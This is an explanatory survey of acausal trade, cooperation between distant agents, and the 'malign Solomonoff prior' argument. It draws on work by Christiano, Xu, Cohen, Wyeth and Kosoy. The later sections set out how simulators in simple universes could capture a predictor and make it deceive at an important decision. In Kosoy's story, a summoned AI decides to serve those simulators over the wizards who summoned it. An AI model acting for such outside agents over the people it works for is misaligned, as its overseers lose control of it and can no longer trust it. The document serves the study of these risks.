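In *Is getting 100% of the lightcone a hundred times better than 1%?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suspects that some possible worlds have vastly more resources than ours, and that agents there would give a small share of their world for a large share of ours. Most of the value we ever achieve might come from such trades. The participant concludes that controlling all of the reachable universe is a hundred times better than controlling 1% of it, because we would have a hundred times as much to trade. Returns may diminish within one world, but expected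 utility is a plain sum over worlds. This argument is strongest when the partner is so much richer that it would give only a tiny fraction of its resources for our whole world, because then the rate of exchange doesn't worsen as we trade more.

### Bargaining weight

Matolcsi expects future civilisations to trade in this way, each with bargaining power in proportion to the total measure of the moments it controls. In the three-world example, whoever controls S has nearly all the bargaining power under simplicity weighting, and whoever controls F has nearly all of it under speed weighting. Under equal caring, those who control the three worlds have equal bargaining power.

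In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) shows how this rule affects the division of the gains. He studies two kinds of agents who agree that three quarters of all agents are kind 1 and one quarter are kind 2. Each agent can divide its resources between the two sets of values, with diminishing returns. Without cooperation, kind 1 gets a utility of 0.75 and kind 2 gets 0.25.

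Treutlein chooses among the possible deals using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's bargaining weight. When he sets these weights to the shares of 3/4 and 1/4, kind 1 gets about 0.92, an improvement of 23%, and kind 2 gets about 0.39, an improvement of 56%. The rare kind therefore gains more in proportion to what it had. With equal bargaining weights, kind 1 would get about 0.88 and kind 2 about 0.48. Counting measure as bargaining power thus reduces the rare kind's gain considerably, but the rare kind still does much better than it would alone.

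Matolcsi's rule is simple if everybody shares one measure. If they don't, the number of chips an agent has depends on who is buying. In the trade condition, the value of a favour done in O depends on n_O, the weight that the agent in S gives to O. The weight that the agent in O gives to its own world makes no difference to the buyer in S.

The same applies to attempts to raise one's own measure. Under UDASSA, a civilisation with the biggest golden obelisk would have more to bargain with, because its moments have shorter descriptions. A partner that uses UDASSA would give more in return for favours done beside the obelisk. Matolcsi would give nothing extra, because he makes an exception for such tricks.

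An agent also competes with other possible sellers in its own world. *Universes can specialize* gives the example of someone elsewhere who badly wants a particular QR code placed in our universe. Whoever places it can't charge what it is worth to the buyer, because anyone else here could place it too, and competition would push the price down to the cost of making it. Measure gives an agent bargaining power only over things that others in the same world couldn't supply more cheaply.

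### Partners with different measures

When the two agents have different measures, the right side of the trade condition no longer cancels. The next table gives the value that v × v′ must exceed for O and S to trade.

| Measure used by the agent in O | Agent in S uses simplicity | Agent in S uses speed | Agent in S cares equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity weighting | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Speed weighting | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 2⁵⁰ |
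| Equal caring | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1 |

The best case for trade is between an agent in O with simplicity weighting and an agent in S with speed weighting. Each thinks the other's world is about 10¹⁵ times as important as its own, so each would devote its own world to the other's values in return for a small influence on the other's world. Both would gain even if each were extremely bad at promoting the other's values.

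In the worst case, the measures are reversed, and each agent thinks its own world is about 10¹⁵ times as important as the other's. They can then trade only if v × v′ is more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In Oesterheld's example, the product reaches 10,000, which is enough to overcome a disagreement of about 13 bits but not one of 100.

Agents may often favour their own worlds in this way. For example, both might weight worlds by simplicity, but each might measure simplicity with the universal computer that seems most natural to it. Suppose each agent's choice makes the description of its own world 10 bits shorter, relative to the other's, than a neutral computer would. The disagreement is then 20 bits, so trade requires v × v′ to be more than about a million. A caring measure that gives extra weight to worlds like one's own has the same effect.

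### Whether such gains are real

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a simpler case in which agents gain from having different weights. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

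We can read this as a trade between two worlds. Starting from an equal split, Alice gives up her half of the green cake, and Bob gives up his half of the red one. The giver loses 20 and the recipient gains 10, so v and v′ are both 1/2 and their product is 1/4. With shared weights, the trade is worthwhile only if the product exceeds 1, so they should split the cake. With their actual weights, the product only has to exceed (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9), or 1/81, so they should trade. Both expect to gain from the trade whenever each gives their favoured colour a probability above two thirds.

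Critch and Russell also proved that the robot can't get this result by waiting to see the cake and then maximising a fixed combination of what Alice and Bob want. Neither cares about the colour once it is known, so a robot that gives them equal priority splits the cake every time. To keep the deal, the robot must give more priority to whoever predicted the observation better. When people share a prior, the priorities stay fixed. Distant agents have no robot to bind them, so each has to keep following the policy after learning which world it is in, as an updateless agent does.

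Economists have doubts about gains of this kind. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that a trade everyone prefers is less compelling when the traders have different beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) discusses what the economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice only because their different beliefs and different values cancel out. The cake deal is open to this objection. If the same probability p that the cake is red is used for both traders, Alice expects 30p from the deal and Bob expects 30(1 − p), a total of 30. A split gives them 40 in total, so no value of p makes both better off with the deal.

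This objection is convincing if the weights are beliefs about a fact. In that case, the agents in O and S can't both be right that the other's world is more important, so at least one of them is giving away its world by mistake. They should first ask why they disagree. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already done so and still disagree.

The objection is much weaker against caring measures. If Alice cares nine times as much about what happens in the red-cake world as in the green-cake one, and Bob the reverse, neither has made a mistake, and the trade gives both more of what they care about. *Universes can specialize* lists different weights on universes among the possible reasons for trade, without specifying whether the weights are preferences or beliefs. The distinction matters because a trade based only on different beliefs is just a bet, whereas one based on different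 preferences can benefit both sides.

### Larger universes

So far each world's weight has come from its program, but it could also depend on the world's size, since a bigger universe contains more to care about. In a LessWrong discussion of unbounded utilities, Christiano said he doesn't give bigger universes more weight for this reason. Comparing a universe of size 10²⁰ with an equally simple one of size 10³⁰, he thought he might care twice as much about the bigger one, though the true figure might be closer to 1.000001 times or no more at all. He didn't find it plausible that he would care 10¹⁰ times as much. Within one universe, though, he thought twice as much flourishing was close to twice as valuable.

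Christiano accepts that he therefore cares less about each life in a bigger universe. To people who find this odd, he replies that a universe copied 10¹⁰ times takes hardly any more bits to describe than the original. Anyone who multiplies by the number of lives should therefore already be thinking mostly about universes copied 3^^^3 times, and the sum over all of them has no finite value.

An agent with Christiano's view would trade, for example, a tenth of a small universe for about a tenth of a bigger one that is equally simple, even though the bigger universe's share contains ten billion times as many lives. An agent that counted every life equally would demand ten billion times as much in return for that share.

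If the agent in the bigger universe counts lives and the one in the smaller universe agrees with Christiano, the right side of the trade condition is 10¹⁰, and they probably won't trade. If their views are swapped, it is 10⁻¹⁰, and nearly any exchange is worthwhile. Speed weighting can bring a life-counting agent close to Christiano's position, because a bigger universe's longer running time can offset its larger population.

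### How quickly the gains shrink

The trade condition treats v and v′ as constants. With diminishing returns, the first small favour is worth the most, so agents may still exchange a little even when their weights differ greatly. How much they gain depends on how quickly returns diminish.

Treutlein compares two cases with two equally common kinds of agents, but each agent thinks others are more likely to be of its own kind. In one case, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. In the other, it grows with the logarithm, as in a model by the engineer Eric Drexler. The gains below follow from Treutlein's formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

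| Weight on the other kind | Gain with square roots | Gain with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square roots, the gain falls roughly with the square of the weight on the other kind once that weight is small. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term he takes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent that gives its partner's world less weight values what happens there less. The partner likewise gives the agent's world less weight, so it spends less on the agent's values. With logarithms, the gain falls much more slowly, because a small amount of resources achieves a large part of what each side wants.

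The worst case in the table of measures has the same form, with each side favouring its own world by a factor of 2⁵⁰. If value grows as the square root of resources, both sides would still gain from trade, but only by about 4 parts in 10³¹. If value grows logarithmically, Treutlein's model allows no trade once the weight on the other kind falls below one divided by the amount of resources, so both sides would need more than about 10¹⁵ units of resources to trade here.

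Treutlein's agents start with the same prior and favour their own kind only after updating on what they are. If they kept their starting weights, as updateless agents do, each agent would give each kind a weight of one half, and they could gain 41% or 93%. Updating is therefore one source of the "tax on trade" that he says different beliefs can impose. Keeping the starting weights doesn't help if those weights differ. Treutlein leaves that case to future work and warns that it could reduce the gains further or break the analysis altogether.

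### Correlation between decisions

All these calculations assume that if one agent helps, the other will too. Oesterheld's reason for expecting this comes from a version of an experiment by Douglas Hofstadter. Each of 20 people chooses either to cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or to defect, which gives themselves $5. Each gets $38 if they all cooperate, but only $5 if they all defect. They can't communicate, but they know that they think alike about such problems. Oesterheld argues that each should cooperate, because doing so makes it more likely that the others will.

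Suppose cooperating raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by c. The expected benefit is then 38c dollars and the cost is $5, so cooperating pays if c is more than about 13 percentage points.

Weak correlation raises the threshold for a trade between two worlds in the same way. If helping raises the chance of receiving help by only 10% on each side, both v and v′ are in effect ten times smaller, so their product must be 100 times larger than before. In Oesterheld's example, this reduces the disagreement the agents can tolerate from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Treutlein similarly argues that doubt about whether other agents reason alike has the same effect as giving them less weight.

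In a very large universe, an agent's choice is also correlated with the choices of many agents who share its values. If it decides to help others, those agents give something up too. Treutlein shows that when there are enough agents, what an agent does with its own resources hardly matters to the total. The agent then has to compare how strongly its decision is correlated with the decisions of agents who want different things and of agents who want the same things. Even if both correlations are weak, the comparison may still favour helping.

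Simplicity weighting by itself creates some correlation between agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that try to predict both their surroundings and their own actions. It includes a proof that under a simplicity prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents there, because universes containing similar agents have shorter descriptions. For example, two unrelated agents might take 1,000 bits each to describe, or 2,000 in total. If the second is instead a variant of the first that takes only 50 bits to specify, the total is 1,050, and the universe has 2⁹⁵⁰ times the weight. Speed weighting would preserve most of this advantage, because running a second agent of the same size roughly doubles the running time at most, which is a penalty of one bit.

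This result gives only limited support for trade, because it shows that there is some correlation but not that there is enough to make trade worthwhile. It also concerns agents described by one program, such as two civilisations in distant parts of the same universe. But O and S have separate programs, and a resemblance between their inhabitants makes neither program shorter.

Similarity can also make trade less useful, since agents who think alike may want the same things. The LessWrong post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* raises this objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the current name for Oesterheld's idea. It argues that the agents whose decisions are linked to a given person's either roughly share that person's values, so there is nothing to gain from trade, or have values that are very hard to predict, so trade would be impossible or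 take a lot of resources. Oesterheld thinks that agents can reason alike about cooperation while wanting different things, and that evolution gives at least weak evidence about what others want.

Oesterheld also argues that an agent needn't receive help from the same agents it helps. For example, the agent in O could serve the agent in F, who serves the agent in S, who serves the agent in O. With a shared measure, some shares benefit all three if the product of their three gains per unit is more than 1. If their measures differ, that product must be more than the product of three ratios, each being how much an agent cares about its own world divided by how much it cares about its helper's. A circle can succeed where a direct trade would fail, because each agent needs to care about only one of the other worlds.

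### Modelling partners and agreeing on norms

Each agent also has to work out what the other would do, and the obvious method is to simulate it. S takes 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to run and all of O takes 2⁴⁰⁰, so nobody in O could simulate more than a tiny part of S. Someone in S could simulate the whole of O with about one part in 10³⁰ of S's computation. An agent in O that uses simplicity weighting is therefore most interested in S, which it can't simulate in full, while one that uses speed weighting is most interested in F, which it could simulate easily.

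Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the paper with the cake example, has since argued that simulation is the wrong method anyway. If two civilisations simulate each other, each simulation contains a simulation of the other, and so on without end. A proof can avoid this regress. Write □x for "x is provable", and let x mean that everyone follows some norm. Suppose each civilisation adopts the rule that it follows the norm if it can prove that □x would lead to x. Together, their rules make the following statement provable:

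□(□x → x) → x.

A result called Payor's Lemma shows that x then follows in a few steps:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, so any proof of x can be turned into a proof of "□x → x".
2. Together with the rules, this means that □x leads to x.
3. The argument so far is itself a proof that □x leads to x, which is what the rules require.
4. Everyone therefore follows the norm.

Each civilisation has to know what rule the others follow, but none has to simulate another. The lemma shows that such an agreement is consistent, not that distant civilisations have adopted it.

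Finding partners is another problem. In *Is getting 100% of the lightcone a hundred times better than 1%?*, one participant worried that the number of possible partners becomes unmanageably large. Another answered that agents don't have to identify each other, because they can estimate the overall effect of a policy, just as people plan for the future without listing every possible outcome. The second participant later stopped thinking that acausal trade on this scale is probably feasible, but still thought it possible in theory.

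A finite measure narrows the search a little. If the total is 1, at most a million worlds can each have more than a millionth of it. But the measure may be spread so thinly that no single world is worth looking for, in which case agents would have to deal with whole classes of worlds at once.

Critch also thinks that trading with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that it would be better to ask what distant civilisations as a whole would value or tolerate, since many of them might then reciprocate. He expects the answer to consist mostly of familiar norms, such as respecting boundaries and asking for consent before entering someone's home or altering their beliefs. This approach reduces the need to know exactly which civilisations exist.

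The measure still affects whether a norm holds. A norm usually requires the same of everybody, so its terms can't be adjusted to suit each party as a trade's can. Suppose a norm requires every civilisation to spend a thousandth of its resources on the others' values. If no world has more than a small part of the measure, each civilisation gives up little and receives help from nearly everywhere. But if the agents in O and S both weight worlds by simplicity, the agent in S gives up a thousandth of a world that is 10¹⁵ times as important as O. It gains from the exchange only if v is more than 10¹⁵. Agents in high-measure worlds would therefore have little reason to follow the norm, unless it required almost nothing of them or there were many other worlds of similar weight.

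Supporters of these ideas currently recommend actions that require little sacrifice and are useful to agents with many different values. Oesterheld recommends ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our wiser descendants can cooperate in this way. Critch recommends everyday kindness, and doesn't expect acausal norms to make AI safe. Matolcsi suggests keeping humanity's options open, lying less and being merciful to the weak. He would leave detailed bargaining until humanity has superintelligent advisers, because nobody now knows which other agents exist, how much measure they have or how their decisions are linked to ours.

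## Whether simulators in simple universes outweigh the world they copy

A distant civilisation could also influence an agent without offering it anything, by changing what the agent expects to see. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that anyone who uses simplicity weighting to predict the future can be influenced in this way. LessWrong's page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 about the argument and its variations.

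The predictor in Christiano's argument uses the universal distribution, usually called the Solomonoff prior when it is used for prediction. The predictor starts with all possible programs and drops each one whose output disagrees with an observation. It then predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. Christiano called the prior "malign" because he expected that, on important questions, most of the weight would belong to programs containing agents who want to influence the prediction.

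### From a simple universe to a false forecast

The argument starts with a company that feeds a camera's bits to such a predictor and is about to make an expensive decision based on the forecast.

1. Some very short programs run universes with simple laws. In some of these universes life evolves, spreads and eventually controls most of what happens.
2. The inhabitants discover how simple their laws are. They realise that programs which run their universe and print something from it have a lot of weight, so they can affect predictions in other universes by controlling what these programs print.
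3. They look for predictors elsewhere that use this prior for important decisions, and work out what those predictors observe. They write the same observations wherever a short program is likely to read them.
4. The programs that read these copies predict the camera correctly, so they keep their votes. When the company's decision arrives, the inhabitants write something else, and the forecast goes wrong in the way they chose.

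*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives an example of the second step. A program might simulate our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, print 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. This program is too long to have much weight, so simulators would look for places easier to describe, such as the region where their universe began.

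The shortest description of a camera on Earth could go through another universe. Xu compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to type a single command, with each letter repeated ten times, that runs quoted text as ordinary code, so most of the program is written in a different language.

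The program for a predictor that is right a million times and then deceives contains only a universe and a rule for reading it. The inhabitants decide for themselves to copy accurately and when to stop, so the program doesn't have to specify the deception. It is longer than the program for a predictor that is always right only because not every civilisation would do this. If one in a thousand does, that adds 10 bits.

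### Xu's estimates

Xu puts rough numbers on the argument, using Conway's Game of Life as his simple universe. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules and can form very complex patterns. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes (of 8 bits each) in one language and 96 in another. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule specifying which cell to read and when. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000.

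Only the lengths of the Game of Life programs are based on existing work. Xu bases the 8-byte figure on small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves, but nobody knows whether any pattern that small leads to intelligent life.

Xu then guesses that our observations contain at least a megabyte of information by the time we use the prior for an important decision. From those observations, one can tell that we are using this prior, that the decision matters and which universal computer we chose. Describing a universe with agents takes at most a thousandth of that length, which leaves plenty of room to describe agents who care about this particular decision. He admits that this step may have the reasoning backwards.

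His last two guesses are about how much simulators gain by targeting. Perhaps only one universe in a million, or in a billion, uses a universal computer on which the simulators' own universe has a short program. The simulators can ignore the rest, which gives them a million to a billion times as much weight in the universes they target, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, they gain another 10 bits by targeting only those decisions.

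The megabyte by itself doesn't tell us which program weighs more, because any program that survives has to account for the same observations. It may also be too high. By Hutter's figures, a program that runs our laws and points to one person needs only about 16,000 bits, or 2,000 bytes, if we leave out quantum randomness. What matters is the difference between the two routes to the camera. The direct route consists of our laws, our initial conditions and a pointer to the camera. The simulators' route has a length of

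u + c + w + n,

where u is the length of their universe's program, c is the length of the rule for reading its output, w reflects how few civilisations would try this, and n is the number of bits needed to pick our camera out of everything they copy. The simulators outweigh the base world if this total is less than the length of the direct route.

Simulators can't copy everything equally often. If they choose what to copy by simplicity weighting, they will seldom choose a camera that is hard to describe, so n contains the length of the direct route too. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen pointed out that this length then cancels from the comparison. The simulators win if

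u + c + w < g,

where g is the number of bits they save by ignoring everything except important predictors.

With Xu's figures for targeting, g is 30 to 40 bits. His estimate of 16 bytes makes u and c together about 128 bits, or 80 bits at the bottom of his range. Even at 80 bits, the simulators would lose by at least 40 bits. But those figures cover only universal computers and decisions. Most ways of reading bits out of a universe don't produce the input of any predictor, and simulators can ignore those too. Picking out one person took 111 bits by Hutter's estimate, and a camera also needs instructions for turning its electrical states into bits. If the simulators avoid most of that length, g could be several hundred bits and they could win easily.

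### The same laws in both worlds

Dai proposed a comparison that removes the need to guess how long the laws are. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes it in full. A base world and a simulators' world have the same deterministic laws but different starting conditions. The simulators have colonised their universe and run a trillion physical reconstructions of the base world, with hidden machines that can change crucial events. The two descriptions are:

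- base world: laws + its starting conditions + pointer to the planet
- one simulation: laws + the simulators' starting conditions + pointer to the simulation

The parts of the descriptions that specify the laws cancel, and Dai sees no reason for the other parts to differ much in length. The simulators' technology and plans add no length, because they arise from the starting conditions. If it takes 80 bits to find either the real planet or any one of the reconstructions, each reconstruction has about the same weight as the planet. Together, the reconstructions have a trillion times the planet's weight, an advantage of 40 bits. If only one civilisation in a thousand ever runs such simulations, the advantage falls to 30 bits, or a factor of a billion.

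A trillion copies have a trillion times the real planet's weight only if each copy is in a separate place that is as easy to find as the real planet. If the simulators instead put all the copies at one site with a 40-bit pointer, finding a particular copy takes another 40 bits for its serial number. Together, the copies then have only the weight that a single copy would have had if it were alone at the site. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post remarked that running a trillion simulations doesn't give a civilisation a trillion times the weight of running one.

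The simulators also have to choose which histories to run. If they guess badly about what sorts of civilisations exist, they might run a history like ours 2⁵⁰ times less often than nature produces it. They would then lose 50 bits, turning the 30-bit advantage into a 20-bit disadvantage. Simulators who sample histories at the natural rate avoid this loss, but they need to know a great deal about how civilisations develop.

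Dai argued that the base world need not gain weight with time, even though every day without an intervention rules out the simulations in which one should have happened. Once the simulators have intervened and seen the result, they can stop that simulation and use the computer for a new one that starts from the untouched history, so there are always simulations that look normal so far.

Wyeth thinks the threat still fades. A theory that predicts an intervention has to specify when it happens, and fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions under 10 bits, however long history lasts. Moments that are easy to single out therefore become rarer, and the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But the descriptions needed to specify moments grow slowly, so Wyeth accepts that the possibility of intervention might influence the predictor for many years, especially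 around important events.

### The simulators' physics against the pointer to us

When the two worlds have different laws, Wyeth reduces the dispute to comparing the length of the simulators' laws with the length of the pointer that leads directly to our planet and our predictor. He first rejected the argument because the simulators also need to specify which planet they are copying. He later saw that their goal supplies most of this information. They want to influence decision-makers, so they look only at planets with life, while the direct program has to rule out observations made inside a star or in a random cloud of dust.

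The direct program could use a similar shortcut. If it can define "important predictor" in a few bits, it can look for important predictors in our universe and ignore the stars and dust. One of Christiano's readers thought such a definition should exist, because if predicting some sequence is widely useful, there should be a simple reason for that. Christiano disagreed, replying that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other object on Earth, only more important. He agreed that the outcome depends on whether it takes fewer bits to define importance or to specify a universe whose inhabitants work out for themselves what is important.

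Wyeth argues that the simulators' lead is limited. Intelligent life fills their universe, so the program for that universe also provides a fairly short description of intelligence. A direct program could run the simulators' universe, identify what comes to dominate it, and search our universe for the same kind of thing. The direct route therefore can't be much longer than the simulators' route, but Wyeth isn't sure which is shorter.

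### Guessing how the program reads its output

Cohen's main objection was that the simulators can't know where to write. He made the argument with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The simulators' universe exists on the machine's work tapes, and the predictions come from a separate output tape that nothing in that universe can observe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely one that writes a 0. So the simulators could understand their physics perfectly and still have no idea how any event in their universe affects the output.

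Cohen thought the inhabitants could infer only that, if somebody is running their universe to make predictions, its output must have matched the data so far. This gives most of them a good reason to change nothing, since a wrong prediction would end their simulation. They should also doubt that the output comes from a simple spot, because a much simpler program could have produced the same bits. It probably depends on the most complicated parts of their world, which they can't control without disrupting their own lives.

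Christiano replied that the simulators don't need to know which rule a program uses. They only need to write their copy somewhere that more rules read than read a particular camera. Suppose that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all reading rules pick up the bits from our camera, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ pick up the most energetic events in a universe. If the simulators encode their copy in those events, it has 2⁴⁰⁰ times the camera's weight. They can also write it in many other places.

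A wrong guess about how the output is read also doesn't produce the opposite of the forecast the inhabitants wanted. If a rule swaps 0s and 1s, the entire copy comes out inverted, so it fails to match the camera's data from the start and loses its influence on the forecast. Christiano also argued that the inhabitants' universe runs in infinitely many programs that differ in how they read the output, so the inhabitants care about the total weight of the programs that print what they want, not about protecting a single simulation.

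He added that simulators could save resources by trying this with a probability of 1%, which reduces their weight by only 7 bits. Cohen compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which lowers the expected price to $1 but gets you the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano answered that influence doesn't fall in proportion to weight. Simulators with 1,000 times the weight of the direct program have 99.9% of the votes, and if they halve their weight, they still have 99.8%.

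Cohen eventually gave his best guess for each step, in bits. For each range, he thought there was a 50% chance that his estimate would fall inside it after an hour's work.

| What the program has to include | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Nothing has been printed before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess how their output is read | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important predictors | 15 | 8–35 |
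| They decide to depart from the copy | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for simulators** | **96** | |
| **Direct search for important predictors** | **30** | 18–100 |

These guesses put the simulators at a 66-bit disadvantage. Christiano answered that a program could replace the first three steps by searching many universes for signals that agents had built to be found. Cohen agreed that this would save a lot of bits, and thought that a search for such signals and a search for important predictors would probably be within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length.

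If we keep his 20 bits for the inhabitants' decisions, the direct search still has the advantage, by 5 to 35 bits. Christiano thought signals would almost certainly be easier to search for, and that a program designed to find them could skip most of the fourth step. He also found it surprising, though not indefensible, that only one civilisation in a million would make the attempt. Their disagreement eventually narrowed to a few dozen bits, which neither had a way to measure.

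### Using a prior that nobody can compute

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem, which is that no computer can calculate the universal distribution. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the distribution as the result of a failed attempt to find a computable universal predictor. The attempt fails because, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, we can take any computable predictor and compute a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts.

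The simulators run on a computer, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact distribution. They can simulate people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly. The simulators' universe has a short program that runs for an extremely long time, so it would get almost no weight. nostalgebraist therefore thinks simulators can influence the exact distribution but can't work out what influence they want, and can't influence the practical approximations even though they can study them.

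He also saw a problem with timing. To know what a predictor will do with their universe's output, the simulators have to simulate a world containing a predictor that runs their own universe. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because it also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies. By the time the inner copy reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment may be far in the simulators' past.

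Several readers replied that the simulators can reason without simulating everything. An expert on a government panel can often guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can play well against an opponent who is thinking about them, even if they assume the opponent's later moves are random.

nostalgebraist answered that small approximations sometimes change the whole result. The thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane wing takes up almost no space, but engineers who leave it out of their calculations get the forces on the wing badly wrong. He suspected that predictors which contain each other behave like this, since small errors could build up from level to level. A reader who defended Christiano called this the crux. He thought it more likely that the errors stay small, but he wasn't extremely confident.

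Christiano and others have studied a hypothetical device for handling such loops, called a reflective oracle. Programs can ask it about other programs that use the same oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. One reader thought any message sent this way would turn into noise, much as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. Another replied that many situations have only a few consistent outcomes. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two of them are consistent with everyone's predictions, the message still carries 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model of simulators and predictors to determine which case applies.

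A computer can at least approximate the universal distribution from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any point. Simulators would have to influence these unfinished calculations, and their ability to do so depends on how the user cuts the calculations short. One obvious way is to limit running time, which might exclude the simulators altogether.

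### Rivals, costs and restraint

There may be many groups of simulators with different aims. If as many want to push a forecast up as down, their efforts might cancel out, and they might not bother to try. Xu doubts this because weight falls so quickly with length that one simple universe may have most of the influence on any given decision, and because different groups will care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally strong groups could share the influence if each acted with a probability of 1%. They could also agree, through acausal trade, to push for a compromise.

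Even if the simulators cancelled each other out, that wouldn't restore the original forecast. Suppose the direct program gives rain a probability of 90%. If simulators have nearly all the weight, split evenly between predicting rain and predicting dry weather, the forecast will be close to 50%. Dai therefore thought the predictor would have to study what the various simulators want, instead of assuming that they cancel out.

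The simulators also need computing power that they could use for other things they value. Christiano argued that this limits how many of them will try, but doesn't prevent them from having most of the votes. While simulators have few votes, a newcomer can gain a lot of influence with little computing power. Attempts should therefore continue until simulators have so many votes that another attempt isn't worthwhile. This assumes that the predictions are valuable enough to justify the search. Xu adds that simulators can do much of the work once and reuse it for attempts on many universes, although it takes far more computing power if they have to reproduce exact historical records.

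If everyone knows that the prior is malign, perhaps nobody will use it, and simulators will have nothing to influence. nostalgebraist made the related point that simulators want reliable predictions too, and if they decide to manipulate others, similar agents elsewhere will probably decide to manipulate them. They might all do better if they left the prior alone and could trust it. This wouldn't protect a predictor against simulators who never intend to use the prior themselves, or protect people who start using it before they have thought of the danger. Xu suggests that the second case might occur in a universe with a lot of computing power, where people could use a close approximation as soon as somebody discovered the prior.

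### Hypotheses stated from the agent's viewpoint

In her review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks the problem comes from the form of the hypotheses and has little to do with the Solomonoff prior itself. The hypotheses are "cartesian", meaning that each one directly predicts the observations the agent will receive. A theory of physics doesn't do this until we add a bridge rule, which specifies which physical events count as the agent's observations. The bridge rule includes the pointer to the agent and the instructions for decoding its sensors.

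A theory of the real world needs a long bridge rule to pick out one robot's camera, because nothing in physics marks that camera out. A theory of the simulators' universe can use a much shorter rule, because the simulators have deliberately put the camera's view where it is easy to read. The simulator theory may therefore outweigh the real-world theory even if it explains nothing else about the world better.

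Kosoy illustrates this with a story. Seven wizards summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world from monsters. The being soon understands the laws of this world, but those laws don't explain why it finds itself as the summoned being instead of a milkmaid or a random clump of water in the sea. It then works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one and focus on the being's point of view. It concludes that the simulators are the ones who really summoned it, and sets out to do what they want.

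According to Kosoy, the attack needs cartesian hypotheses, a preference for simple explanations, and enough intelligence to estimate what other universes contain. A neural network might have all three, and she doesn't expect a penalty on running time to be a reliable defence. One reader couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument about what other universes contain. Kosoy answered that this is only because nobody has developed such a theory yet, and that one would be more convincing if it explained, for example, the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain.

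The same reader suggested designing an AI to stop and ask for help when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. If it ignored small conflicts, simulators would still influence it, because from a Cartesian viewpoint their hypotheses are astronomically more likely than the true one.

Kosoy's remedy, developed with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is a theory whose hypotheses describe physical states and the results of computations, without mentioning the agent's sensors. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe carries out. Since the agent is itself a computation, it can locate itself by checking where the universe runs it. It doesn't need a separate bridge rule for each hypothesis, so simulators can't gain an advantage by supplying a shorter one. Simulators could still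 run the agent, and a hypothesis that contained them would still imply this, but it would have to compete on how well it described the world.

An "infra-Bayesian" agent can use a set of probability distributions where it has no good reason to choose one. In AXRP's interview with Kosoy (2022), the host gives the example of a stream of bits in which a third of the odd-numbered bits are ones. A reasoner committed to fair coin tosses has ruled this out, but a set of distributions may include it. This matters because no agent can simulate every universe it needs to consider, so its hypotheses usually don't include the exact truth.

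Kosoy has since said that the strongest objection to the theory is that it conflicts with human preferences. Its agents can never prefer that fewer computations run, whereas most people would rather nobody ran a simulation of someone suffering. Every solution she knows of requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She still considers the theory her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself.

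### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth long thought that using the universal distribution was the correct way to reason about the evidence. On that view, if it gives simulators substantial weight, so should we, and their influence on it isn't an attack. He changed his mind after conversations with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat at a conference. His reason was that the predictor doesn't assume it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts, whereas we know that anything reasoning about our universe from our observations is part of that universe. The predictor therefore assigns low probability to its data coming from a robot or a brain, and simulators can offer an explanation for why they do.

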